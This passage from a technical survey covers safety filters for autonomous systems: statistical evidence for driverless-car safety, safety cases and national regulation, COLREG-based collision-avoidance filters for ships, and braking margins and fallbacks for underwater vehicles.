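A fleet would have to drive that far without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate is no higher than the national average. With one fatal crash, the distance would rise to about 430 million miles. Showing that the fleet is at least twice as safe as the average would take about 550 million miles without a fatal crash. These figures hold only if the software and driving conditions stay the same throughout, but a manufacturer may update the software many times and move into new cities.

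Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers sooner on less severe crashes, because these are more common. Researchers at Waymo, led by Kusano, published a comparison in 2025 based on 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. This is good evidence that the cars were involved in fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have been, but the distance is too short to compare deaths alone, since human drivers at the national rate would have had only about 0.6 fatal crashes over it.

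Comparisons between the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers depend on how the human rate is calculated. People often don't report minor crashes, while driverless-car companies in the United States have to report many of theirs, so researchers adjust the human figures upwards. They also have to compare similar roads, because crash rates in central San Francisco differ from those on a rural highway. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to report miles driven along with crashes, because a crash count means little without the mileage.

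A specific failure can also go unnoticed when the injury rate is low. Waymo says its closed-lane incidents injured nobody, so they would not add to its injury statistics. An authority that looked only at those statistics would have no reason to act until somebody was hurt.

Measuring events that often precede crashes can give earlier warnings. The European Commission tested how well two measures distinguish crashes from normal driving, using American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports scores of 0.88 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.83 for the time left before a collision at current speeds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A safety filter already calculates quantities like these at every step. A manufacturer could record how often the filter intervenes and how much margin is left, then investigate if the numbers get worse.

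### The risk of a one-sided argument

The manufacturer writes the safety case and wants the car approved. Critics argue that this encourages people to collect evidence for the conclusion they already hold and to stop once they have enough. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations".

This has happened in aviation. A British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as paperwork and failed to deal with the fire hazard that probably caused the loss.

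Defenders of safety cases blame poor review, and reply that a safety case at least gives reviewers something specific to challenge. A hazard can be left out of a table of test results without anyone noticing, whereas in a safety case engineers have to explain how the results support the claim. The UN rules provide for independent review, assessment by the authority and in-service reporting. Safety engineers can also write down the strongest objections to each claim and show how they dealt with them. One objection to the sensing claim above is that the reference sensors may miss the same people as the car's own sensors.

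A formal proof helps with part of this problem because a computer can check each step, regardless of the result the manufacturer wants. But the manufacturer still chooses the assumptions. It could assume that pedestrians never run or that the brakes always work like new, and produce a valid proof that a dangerous car is safe. Reviewers of such a case should spend most of their time on the assumptions.

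It is uncertain whether they will have the time and skill. The Alliance says that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases at the depth envisaged in the GTR. It wants manufacturers to be allowed to use reviewers from a separate part of the company, partly to protect trade secrets. It also worries that American courts could treat a company's internal safety analyses as admissions. That would give engineers a reason not to write down their doubts, which would make the safety case less useful.

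### Guidance and national rules

The UN working party on automated vehicles has prepared a guidance document on both instruments, dated 13 November 2026. It describes evidence that could satisfy each requirement and is meant to help authorities reach similar decisions, but it creates no new obligations. The World Forum had it on its November agenda and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

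Several problems remain unresolved. A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack a matching assessment, as well as assessments that lack a matching requirement. Another paper considers whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from the car. Separate approval would avoid repeated reviews, but a filter proved safe for a car that brakes at 6 m/s² might not be safe in a heavier car that brakes at only 5 m/s². Negotiators plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

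The European Union has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, but manufacturers could register only 1,500 vehicles of each type per year under the small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting this limit in March 2026, starting with cars that park themselves. It also aligned several definitions with the UN's.

The parking rules are stricter than the general UN requirement. The car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anything on or crossing its path in the direction of travel. A filter can turn this into a speed limit. Suppose a child could step out from behind a pillar 2 m ahead, the car reacts in 0.2 s and it brakes at 6 m/s². It must then stay below about 14 km/h:

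0.2v + v²/12 ≤ 2, so v ≤ 3.8 m/s

In a car park, unlike on a city street, this costs little time.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is close to the UN standard. According to the Scottish Law Commission, the Law Commissions, whose work led to the Act, also considered requiring self-driving vehicles to be safer than the average driver, or as safe as a driver who never causes an accident. A vehicle needs technical approval and then separate authorisation as self-driving. In 2025 the government aimed to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

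China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rules would build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions. For example, the standard's fallback provisions require a car to be able to change lanes and to aim for a safe stop at the roadside, or to stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

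The United States voted for the GTR but regulates vehicles differently. Manufacturers certify their own products against federal standards, which must be objective and testable, and NHTSA steps in later if it finds a defect. The Alliance says the agency currently has no authority to review safety cases before cars go on sale. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text may still influence regulators and manufacturers. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters include safety cases, work zones and what a car should do after a crash.

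## Ships on the open sea: collision rules as constraints on steering

The open sea has no lanes or traffic lights, so when two ships are heading for the same point, their crews need rules to determine which ship will turn and in which direction. These rules are in the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREG), a 1972 convention. The Aachen filter had no right-of-way rules, but a filter for a ship needs them because the ship's safety depends partly on what the other crew expects it to do.

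*Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) presents such a filter for a simulated container ship. The controller learns to steer the ship to a goal, and the filter uses masking to restrict it to manoeuvres that comply with a mathematical version of the rules.

### Who gives way

COLREG describes three ways in which two ships under power can be on course to collide:

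- In a head-on encounter, both ships turn to starboard (right), so that they pass each other port side to port side (left to left).
- In a crossing encounter, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, also by turning to starboard.
- In an overtaking encounter, the faster ship coming up from behind keeps clear and may pass on either side.

In a crossing or overtaking encounter, the ship that does not give way is the *stand-on vessel* and has to keep its course and speed, because if both ships manoeuvred, each could undo the other's action. Suppose ship A is heading north, and ship B, ahead on A's right, is heading west. A gives way by turning right to pass behind B. If B turned left at the same time to pass behind A, the two could still collide. Under Rule 17, whose American text appears in FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*, a stand-on vessel such as B that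 takes action in a crossing should, if circumstances allow, avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side.

### One rule, symbol by symbol

The duties were first written in temporal logic by Krasowski and Althoff, in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, three years before they built the filter. With the filter's time limits in seconds, the rule for a ship that has to give way in a crossing is:

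G( C → ( F[0,130] T ∧ F[60,200] ¬K ) )

- G means "at every moment of the voyage".
- C means that a lasting crossing encounter is about to begin. The ships are not in one now, but if both keep their course and speed, they will be in one from the next time step until 60 s from now.
- The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true too".
- F[0,130] means "at least once within the next 130 s", and T means that the ship has turned at least 20° to starboard.
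- ∧ means "and".
- K means that the ships are on a collision course, and ¬ means "not". F[60,200] ¬K therefore requires the danger to be over at some moment between 60 and 200 s from now.

An encounter counts as a crossing if the ships are on a collision course and the other ship is between 5° and 112.5° to the right of the bow and pointing towards the left. The 60 s at the start keep the rule from applying to encounters that disappear by themselves.

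COLREG sets none of these time limits. It requires the ship giving way to take early and substantial action, and leaves the rest to the crew's judgement. A computer can check only numbers, so Krasowski and Althoff chose the limits based on the convention and expert knowledge.

| Idea in COLREG | Number in the 2024 filter |
|---|---|
| Risk of collision | On their present courses, the ships would come too close within 420 s |
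| Early action | The turn is complete within 130 s |
| Substantial action | A turn of at least 20° |
| Safe distance | At least two lengths of the other ship |
| Keeping course | A change of less than 10° |
| Safe speed | At most 9.5 m/s (18 knots) |

If two ships cross at right angles, each at 15 knots, a horizon of 420 s means that one of them has to act when they are about 4.5 km apart. Krasowski and Althoff think this may be too cautious near the coast.

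They checked an earlier version of the formulas against the recorded tracks of 1,298 ships off the United States in January 2019, and about 98% of the ships complied with every rule. But a ship can't break a rule about giving way if it never meets another ship on a collision course. The result is therefore good evidence that the formulas seldom classify ordinary navigation as a violation, but much weaker evidence that 20° and 420 s are the right values.

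### From the rules to a list of permitted actions

At each moment, the filter has to know which rule applies. It uses a *statechart*, a diagram of possible situations and the conditions for moving between them. This one has six states, and each permits different actions:

- With no encounter, the controller may combine any of seven accelerations with any of seven turning rates.
- As the stand-on vessel, it may only hold its course and speed.
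- In a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter where it has to give way, it may choose only turns that the filter has verified.
- In an emergency, it has no choice, and a conventional program steers the ship.

An emergency takes priority over everything else, and a duty to give way takes priority over a duty to stand on. Krasowski and Althoff prove that two ships can never be in more than one of the four encounter states at once, and that the statechart switches between states exactly as the formulas require.

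The filter finds permitted turns by searching through short sequences of 40 s commands. The first command must turn the ship by at least 20°. Turning at 0.012 radians per second changes the heading by 27° in 40 s, and the fastest permitted rate changes it by 41°, so only these two rates qualify. The filter simulates the turn and checks that the ships stay apart throughout and are no longer on a collision course at the end. If the turn fails this check, the filter tries turning for another 40 s, or straightening out and either keeping speed or accelerating. It can keep adding commands until the sequence reaches 200 s. The controller then chooses one of the sequences that passed and must follow it until the danger is over.

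During this search, the filter assumes that the other ship keeps its course and speed, and adds a margin of two ship lengths around that ship's outline. This is much less cautious than using reachable sets, as in Aachen, but it matches COLREG, which requires the stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed. In a head-on encounter, the other ship should turn away as well, so the assumption is conservative.

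Unlike the braking example at the start, this filter has no proof that an admissible action always exists. Someone has to tune the time limits by hand so that the ship detects every encounter early enough to finish giving way before an emergency begins. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that theorem provers could check this, but expect the proof to be difficult.

### When the other ship breaks the rules

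The filter detects emergencies by calculating the other ship's reachable set, which is every position it could reach within three minutes. The calculation limits that ship's speed to 10 m/s and its acceleration to 0.045 m/s² in any direction. After one minute, the other ship could be up to 81 m from where its present course would take it, and after three minutes up to about 730 m, if the speed limit allows. If the reachable set overlaps the controlled ship's path, the emergency program takes over.

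The program normally steers for a point behind the other ship's stern. Doing so would make matters worse if the other ship is ahead and approaching, so in that case the program first turns 90° to the side. If the other ship is far behind and speeding up is certain to resolve the situation, the program accelerates for a minute and stays on course. The emergency ends when the other ship is behind, moving away, and more than 350 m distant, twice the container ship's length.

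COLREG does not define what it means to minimise the risk of a collision, so Krasowski and Althoff say that they cannot verify these manoeuvres. Their proof shows that the ship starts the emergency procedure when the formula requires it, but not that the procedure works.

### What happened in simulation

The experiment used 2,000 randomly generated encounters, 1,400 for training and 600 for testing. The ships started about 2 to 3.5 km from the point where they would meet, at speeds of 3 to 7 m/s. Each type of controller had ten training runs of three million steps, each starting from different random values. The baseline controller lost reward for collisions, but its training did not include COLREG. The "rule reward" controller also lost reward for approaching the other ship in ways that COLREG discourages. Penalizing such approaches was the usual method at the time. The third controller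 was trained with the filter.

| Controller | Reached its goal | Collided | Rule violations per run | Time steps in emergency mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule reward | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Baseline, filter added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Rule reward, filter added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Trained with the filter | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |

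Rewarding controllers for following the rules made little difference to collisions or violations. The filter eliminated both, and the controller trained with it reached its goal only about four percentage points less often than the best unfiltered controller. The filtered cars in Aachen reached fewer than a third of their goals. The difference may be partly that a ship on the open sea has plenty of room to turn away and then resume its course, though the studies are too different for a close comparison.

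Controllers did badly when the filter was added only after training. Krasowski and Althoff think the filter put them in situations that had been rare in training, such as being far off course after giving way.

In the last row, the zero for collisions is stronger evidence than the zero for violations. The filter and the count of violations use the same formulas, so zero violations mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The proof does not rule out collisions, so zero collisions is an experimental result. By the 3/n rule, no collisions in 600 scenarios is compatible with a rate of up to 0.5% in encounters like these. The other ships in these scenarios also kept almost exactly to their course and speed. Some failed to give way, but none turned suddenly towards the controlled ship.

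A second test used 49 close encounters from the recorded American traffic. The filtered controllers again had no collisions or violations, but the unfiltered ones collided in only two of 490 runs (0.41%), too few to show a difference. Adding the filter after training also did much less harm than in the first test, probably because the real encounters were easier than the random ones.

All these results assume a single other ship, exact knowledge of its position and speed, and open water without shallows, islands or shipping lanes.

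### A filter that plans 25 seconds ahead

A predictive safety filter can handle islands and several ships, because it checks distances instead of rules. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, tested one on a simulation of Cybership II, a 1:70 scale model of a supply ship. The learned controller proposes a command u_L, made up of a forward thrust and a turning force. The filter then looks for a plan of 50 commands, each lasting half a second, that solves this problem:

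minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖²

subject to

- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), so the plan follows the model of the ship's motion from its present state x₀
- distance to every obstacle ≥ 5 m at every step
- distance to every obstacle ≥ 5 m + d at the last step
- thrust, turning force and speeds within their limits
- νᵀPν ≤ 1 at the last step

The ship carries out only the first command, u₀, and half a second later the computer solves the problem again. Like the supervisor on the cruise controller, the filter changes the learned command as little as possible. Vaaler and colleagues penalized changes in thrust more heavily than changes in turning force, so the filter tends to steer around an obstacle rather than slow down.

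The last condition defines the *terminal safe set*. In it, ν is the ship's forward, sideways and turning speeds at the end of the plan, and P is a matrix that the engineers compute in advance. If the condition holds, a simple backup controller can keep the ship within a distance d of where the plan ended. The condition serves the same purpose as requiring a car's plan to end with the car stopped.

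Several simplifications weaken the guarantee. Vaaler and colleagues derived P for a linear approximation of the ship's motion, and note that P still needs checking against the full model. The terminal condition uses the obstacles' positions at the end of the plan, so it doesn't cover a ship that keeps approaching after that. The distance limits are soft, so the solver may break them, with a large penalty, when it cannot satisfy them. The solver therefore always returns a command, but the command may be unsafe.

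Vaaler and colleagues tested the controller with and without the filter in 100 random scenes at each level of difficulty. With stationary obstacles, the unfiltered controller avoided collisions in 98% of scenes. Moving ships lowered this to 96%, and adding currents and outside forces lowered it to 95%. The currents reached about 20% of the model's top speed, and the forces about 20% of its maximum thrust. The filtered controller had no collisions in any of these tests. However, the filter had an advantage because it received the speed of every other ship and the unfiltered controller did not. When the filter used only distance measurements, it failed to prevent some collisions with moving ships during training.

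Further tests used maps and recorded ship tracks from the Trondheim fjord and nearby waters. On a route across the fjord, the unfiltered controller collided in 17% of runs and the filtered one in none. The filtered controller collided once in 100 runs in a narrow entrance with two-way traffic, and twice in 100 runs among hundreds of small islands. In other runs among the islands, it got stuck because every way forward passed too close to land.

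The collision in the narrow entrance came from the filter's assumption that other ships hold their course and speed. A ship was about to cross safely ahead when it turned to starboard, towards the controlled ship, which no longer had enough thrust or room to avoid it. The recorded ships don't react to the controlled one, so a real crew might have acted differently. But COLREG requires a ship giving way to turn to starboard, so the filter's assumption will often be wrong when other ships follow the rules.

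The filter can also accept manoeuvres that break COLREG, which is just as serious a problem. None of its constraints comes from those rules, so it would accept a turn to port in a head-on encounter if its prediction showed the ships staying 5 m apart. If the other ship's crew turned to starboard, as the rules require, both ships would turn toward the same side.

The filter makes training much safer. In the first 200,000 steps with stationary obstacles, the unfiltered controller crashed in about 40% of its runs and the filtered one never crashed. But a controller can come to depend on its filter. A controller trained with no penalty for approaching obstacles or for being corrected avoided collisions in only 23% of scenes once the filter was turned off. A controller trained with a penalty for corrections avoided collisions in 94% of scenes, and one trained with a penalty for approaching obstacles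 did so in 99%.

### Training on deliberate failures

Random training scenes contain few difficult encounters. *Falsification-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Motion Planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) uses *falsification*, a computer search for scenes in which the controller breaks a rule, and then trains the controller on those scenes.

The search needs a measure of how close the controller came to a violation. *Signal temporal logic* provides one by giving each formula a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the formula holds and negative if it does not. If the rule requires a turn of at least 20°, a turn of 26° scores +6° and a turn of 14° scores −6°. The score for "A and B" is the lower of the two scores, and the score for "at least once" is the highest over the period. Müller and colleagues convert all scores to seconds, roughly the time needed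 to undo the result, so that they can compare angles with distances.

Every 5,000 training steps, the computer creates six new scenes. In each, it tries ten sequences of commands for the other ship, keeps the ones with the lowest scores, and tries new sequences similar to them, for up to ten rounds. The other ship must also obey COLREG, so it can't produce a violation just by ramming the controlled ship. A rule such as "if there is a crossing, turn" is also satisfied when there is no crossing, so the search first looks for commands that bring about an encounter, then for ones that make the controller respond wrongly.

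Müller and colleagues compared this with training on 10,000 random scenes and tested both on another 10,000. The table shows the share of encounters in which the controller gave way correctly, averaged over five training runs.

| Encounter | Random scenes | Scenes from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 93% | 96% |
| Head-on | 96% | 98% |
| Overtaking | 78% | 94% |

The search helped most with overtaking, where the standard deviation between training runs fell from 29 to 3 percentage points. Some of the controllers trained on random scenes had therefore probably never learned to overtake properly. The search also made controllers less likely to stay out of situations where the rules apply. They got into encounters in 43% of test scenes, compared with 32% for the controllers trained on random scenes.

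A controller that gives way wrongly in 2% to 6% of encounters is still far from a guarantee. Müller and colleagues suggest combining their training with masking and expect the filter to intervene less often as a result. Fewer interventions would be useful because the filter halved the success of controllers that had not trained with it, but nobody has yet tested the combination.

### How long the stand-on vessel should wait

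Holding course leads to a collision if the other ship does nothing, so Rule 17 sets out three stages in the American text in CustomsMobile's *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*. The stand-on vessel must first keep its course and speed. It may act as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship is not giving way, and it must act once the ships are so close that the other ship can no longer avoid a collision alone.

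Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) at DNV, a company that checks ships against technical standards, set numerical limits for these stages in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*. They use their formulas to score a system's performance in simulations, not to restrict its actions. The limits depend on the time left until the ships are closest. The distances below are for two ships crossing at right angles at 15 knots.

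| Time left | Distance apart | What the stand-on vessel should do |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7 minutes | More than 4.6 km | Hold course and speed |
| 5 to 7 minutes | 3.3 to 4.6 km | It may manoeuvre |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 1.3 to 3.3 km | It must manoeuvre |
| Less than 2 minutes | Less than 1.3 km | The ships should never get this close |

Time alone is a poor guide when one ship slowly catches up with another. At a closing speed of 1 m/s, five minutes corresponds to only 300 m. Pedersen and colleagues therefore add minimum distances based on the size of the other ship. They give the limits of two, five and seven minutes as examples and say that the limits should vary with the ship and the location.

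The 2024 filter requires the stand-on vessel to hold its course until an emergency begins, even though Rule 17 permits it to act earlier.

### Seamanship and justified departures

This difference illustrates a more general objection to the whole approach. A filter that removes every action outside its formulas could remove the one that a good captain would choose. COLREG was written for experienced sailors and was not intended as a complete list of instructions. Under Rule 2, in the text published by NOAA, the American nautical charting agency, following the other rules doesn't excuse neglect of a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen". Crews must also consider all dangers and special circumstances, including the limitations of the ships involved, that may make it necessary to depart from the rules "to avoid immediate danger".

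The 2024 formulas require a ship giving way to turn by at least 20°, even if there is shallow water on that side. A captain might slow down instead. Pedersen and colleagues describe Rule 8 as allowing a ship to avoid a collision by changing its speed as well as its course.

Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the order of priority may conflict with Rule 13(d). Suppose a faster ship comes up from behind and moves out to the right of a slower one. From the slower ship, it may then look like a ship crossing from the right, in which case the formulas would require the slower ship to give way. Under Rule 13(d), however, the faster ship remains the overtaking vessel until it is well past, whatever its later bearing. A ship could therefore be proven to follow the formulas and still break the law.

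Krasowski and Althoff partly address this by adding the emergency rule, which their earlier paper left out because it depends too much on traffic, obstacles and weather. They placed it above all the other rules so that the ship can abandon its ordinary duties when a collision is close. The numbers in the formulas can also be adjusted, and someone who disagrees with a limit can at least see what it is. That is harder with a neural network that has learned the rules through rewards, or with a planner that contains them implicitly.

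This is a good answer for mistakes that better formulas could correct, such as the one about Rule 13(d), and a reasonable one for an emergency with one other ship in open water. It does not cover dangers that the formulas leave out, such as a sandbank, because the emergency rule responds only to the other ship. Pedersen and colleagues wrote a formula for Rule 2, but it only checks that the safety zones around the ships never overlap. This is useful for testing but covers much less than the ordinary practice of seamen.

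### Three ships or more

Collision rules work least well as steering constraints when more than two ships meet. COLREG defines each encounter for a pair of ships, so a third ship can create contradictory duties. For example, a ship that is being overtaken must hold its course, but it must also turn if another ship is crossing from its right. The filter would then leave no action that satisfies both duties. This can happen while the ships are still kilometres apart, so the emergency rule does not help.

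Krasowski and Althoff conclude that nobody can prove compliance in such cases until regulators extend COLREG. A human crew has to decide anyway, and Rule 2 lets it use its judgement.

Pedersen and colleagues tested one such conflict. A 150 m ship sailing east meets one ship head-on while another crosses from its port side. The 150 m ship should turn to starboard for the ship ahead and hold its course for the crossing one. Neither of the other ships manoeuvres. The table compares two ways of handling this conflict, scored from −1 to 1, where a negative score is a violation.

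| Rule | Turning to starboard: ship ahead | Turning to starboard: crossing ship | Full circle first: ship ahead | Full circle first: crossing ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (avoiding danger) | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 (clear action in good time) | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 14 (head-on) | 0.86 | – | 0.80 | – |
| 17 (standing on) | – | −1.00 | – | 1.00 |

Turning to starboard at once took the ship well clear of the one ahead but very close behind the crossing one. Sailing in a full circle first gave the crossing ship time to pass, and every score was positive. The top score for Rule 17 is surprising, because a ship sailing in a circle is not holding its course. The formula may have allowed the circle because the crossing ship was already less than seven minutes away. The score for Rule 8 was only 0.01, and a slightly larger safety zone would have turned it into a violation.

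Scores like these can identify the least bad option when a strict filter would reject them all. They can't guarantee that a good option exists, and the result depends on how the engineers choose the zones.

Another option is to steer by the rules normally and put a hard constraint only on distance. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) reports that filters based on barrier functions can eliminate collisions between uncrewed boats in situations that COLREG does not cover. Boats that also followed COLREG resolved their encounters more efficiently than boats using the filter alone. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) uses the same arrangement on real boats. Because the boats don't share their commands, each boat's filter assumes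 that every other boat may turn hard towards it at full speed.

Such a filter no longer provides proof that the vessel obeys the rules, and crowded water remains difficult. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, combined a learned controller with a barrier function that widens the safety margin when position estimates are poor. They chose this partly because switching between discrete traffic rules can cause abrupt changes in commands. In simulations with ten other ships, more than in training, the combined system succeeded in 82% of runs.

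## Underwater vehicles: constraints with poor sensing and no radio link

Seawater blocks satellite radio signals, so the safety filter on a submerged vehicle can't get the vehicle's position from satellites, as a ship's filter can. The vehicle has to estimate its own position, find obstacles by sound and handle most problems without an operator. The safe set and the fallback work the same way as on a car, but the margins have to cover much larger errors.

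### What changes below the surface

Between satellite fixes, an underwater vehicle works out its position from its measured speed and heading, so the error grows with distance. The Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) planned a 97 km mission off California in October 2019. The mission file, *MARS 2KM CIRCLE.cfg*, makes the vehicle surface for a fix about every 3.6 km on one stretch. If the error is 0.5% of the distance travelled, it reaches about 18 m between those fixes.

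The vehicle detects obstacles with sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and times the echoes. *EROAS* (Mane, Gurikar and colleagues, 2024) simulates a forward-looking sonar that covers 90° from side to side and detects objects 2 to 60 m away. Each beam is 20° tall, and the sonar doesn't measure where within that height an echo came from, so the vertical position of an object 20 m away is uncertain by about 7 m.

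The vehicle's motion is also harder to model. When it accelerates, it has to accelerate some of the surrounding water too, which engineers count as *added mass*. The BlueROV2, a small robot common in research, has a mass of 13.5 kg but accelerates forwards as if it had another 6.4 kg, according to the model used in *Safety-Critical Trajectory Tracking Control with Safety-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025). In a current, the vehicle's speed through the water, which affects drag, also differs from its speed over the seabed, which affects the risk of hitting something.

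An operator can seldom step in quickly. Unless the vehicle has a cable, messages usually travel by sound, which takes two thirds of a second per kilometre and carries little data. An old engineering mission for one of MBARI's long-range vehicles, *Deprecated/Engineering/depthLimit.xml*, sets the time between contacts at 60 minutes.

### Limits and fallbacks

Operators program fixed limits into a mission. MBARI's limits on depth and time apply throughout the mission, according to the manual for the seabed-mapping software MB-System. Engineers can also write limits in temporal logic, as *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) does for a simulated vehicle whose learned controller follows a pipeline.

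| Limit | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | At most 210 m, with an abort at 220 m | MBARI's 2019 mission |
| Height above the seabed | At least 30 m | MBARI's 2019 mission |
| Mission time | 32.3 hours, 120% of the expected time | MBARI's 2019 mission |
| Distance from shore | At least 3 km | MBARI's engineering mission |
| Distance from a structure | Between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 s | The pipeline study |

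The 2019 file also sets the pitch at 20° nose-up for climbing and 20° or 30° nose-down for diving. A steeper dive would bring the vehicle down faster and tilt a downward-looking sonar further from vertical.

An energy limit has to account for the return trip. Suppose a vehicle draws 100 W and travels through the water at 1.5 m/s. Returning over 10 km takes 185 Wh in still water but 278 Wh against a current of 0.5 m/s. The vehicle must turn back while its battery still holds enough energy for the return, plus a reserve. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains controllers to keep within a power budget. That limit applies to an expected value, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular vehicle will get home.

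The usual fallback is to return to the surface, where radio and satellite navigation work again. ArduSub, open-source control software for small underwater vehicles, can do this automatically after a leak, according to ArduPilot's *Internal Leak Failsafe*. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* describes a similar response if the voltage stays too low for 10 seconds. Surfacing is slow compared with stopping a car. A vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s and pitched up 20°, as in the 2019 mission, takes six and a half minutes to surface from 200 m.

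If the thrusters fail, the vehicle can drop weight and float up. Impossible Metals, a seabed-mining company, says its robots would release the load in their hopper. If the electronics also fail, a fuse that corrodes in seawater releases the load after about a week and a half. Each robot also carries a locating beacon with its own power supply.

Another option is to hover. The ArduSub settings described in *Safety Setup Page (Failsafes)* include holding position, or holding depth if the vehicle doesn't know its position. But hovering uses energy, and many torpedo-shaped vehicles need to keep moving to steer.

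Surfacing is itself dangerous in several situations:

- Under ice, the vehicle can't reach the air, and dropping its weights would only press it against the ice. The Swedish research vehicle Ran disappeared under Antarctica's Dotson Ice Shelf in January 2024.
- In a shipping lane, it may come up in front of a ship whose crew can't see it.
- Under an oil platform, in a wreck or in a flooded tunnel, it may hit the structure above or get stuck.
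- On a military mission, it may reveal its position.

In these places, designers need a different fallback, such as returning to open water along a route the vehicle has already travelled. The safe set then contains only states with enough energy left for that route. The choice of route also matters. In a simulated task in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), the fallback reliably steers the vehicle to an opening at the surface, but it does not account for a contaminated zone and goes straight through it.

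### How high above the seabed to start braking

Suppose a vehicle is descending at 1 m/s and can slow its descent by 0.05 m/s². Its sonar measures the height above the seabed once a second, with an error of up to 0.5 m. To avoid hitting the bottom, it must start braking when the measured height is no less than

v²/(2a) + vT + e = 10 + 1 + 0.5 = 11.5 m

Here v is the speed of descent, a the deceleration, T the time between sonar readings and e the sonar error. The first term is the braking distance, and the second is how far the vehicle can descend before the next reading.

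In a downward current of 0.2 m/s, the vehicle approaches the seabed at 1.2 m/s and needs 14.4 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 16.1 m. The 20% increase in speed raises the required height by 40%, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A horizontal current can have the same effect over sloping ground. If it carries the vehicle an extra 1 m/s towards a slope that rises 1 m in every 5 m, the gap to the seabed closes 0.2 m/s faster.

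Model errors and missing data also add to the height. In the third row below, the engineers left added mass out of the deceleration calculation, and added mass makes up the same share of the total as it does for the BlueROV2 moving forwards.

| Case | Braking distance (m) | Descent between readings (m) | Sonar error (m) | Required height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
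| Downward current of 0.2 m/s | 14.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 16.1 |
| Added mass left out of the model | 14.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 16.2 |
| Three sonar readings missing in a row | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Current, and added mass left out | 21.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 22.9 |

The calculation also assumes that the vehicle can detect rising ground in time. The torpedo-shaped vehicle in *Testing and Evaluation of Underwater Vehicle Using Hardware-In-The-Loop Simulation with HoloOcean* (2025) had no forward-facing sensor, so the engineers had to keep it higher above the bottom. It followed a reservoir bed successfully, but the bed sloped gently.

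### Learning the error in the model

Li and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the model's error instead of allowing for it with a larger margin. Their simulated BlueROV2 has to follow a moving target point without hitting obstacles. Every 0.1 s, a quadratic program like the one on the cruise controller computes the smallest thruster commands that satisfy two constraints. The first makes the tracking error shrink at a set rate, though the program can relax it for a penalty. The second is a barrier condition that the program cannot relax.

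The margin h in the barrier condition is the distance to the obstacle minus a required safe distance. As with the car that responds gradually, the command appears only in the second derivative of h, so the condition has the form

h″ + k₁h′ + k₂h ≥ 0

where h′ is the rate at which the margin changes, h″ is the rate at which h′ changes, and the designers choose k₁ and k₂. The program knows h and h′ from the vehicle's position and speed, but it has to calculate h″ from a model of the vehicle. Errors in mass and drag enter the constraint there.

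The network supplies a correction α + βu to the calculated h″, where u is the thruster command, and a similar correction for the tracking constraint. It does not choose the command itself. During training, its reward is higher the closer the corrected values are to the true ones, which are available from the simulator. The reward is reduced for tracking errors, collisions and running out of time.

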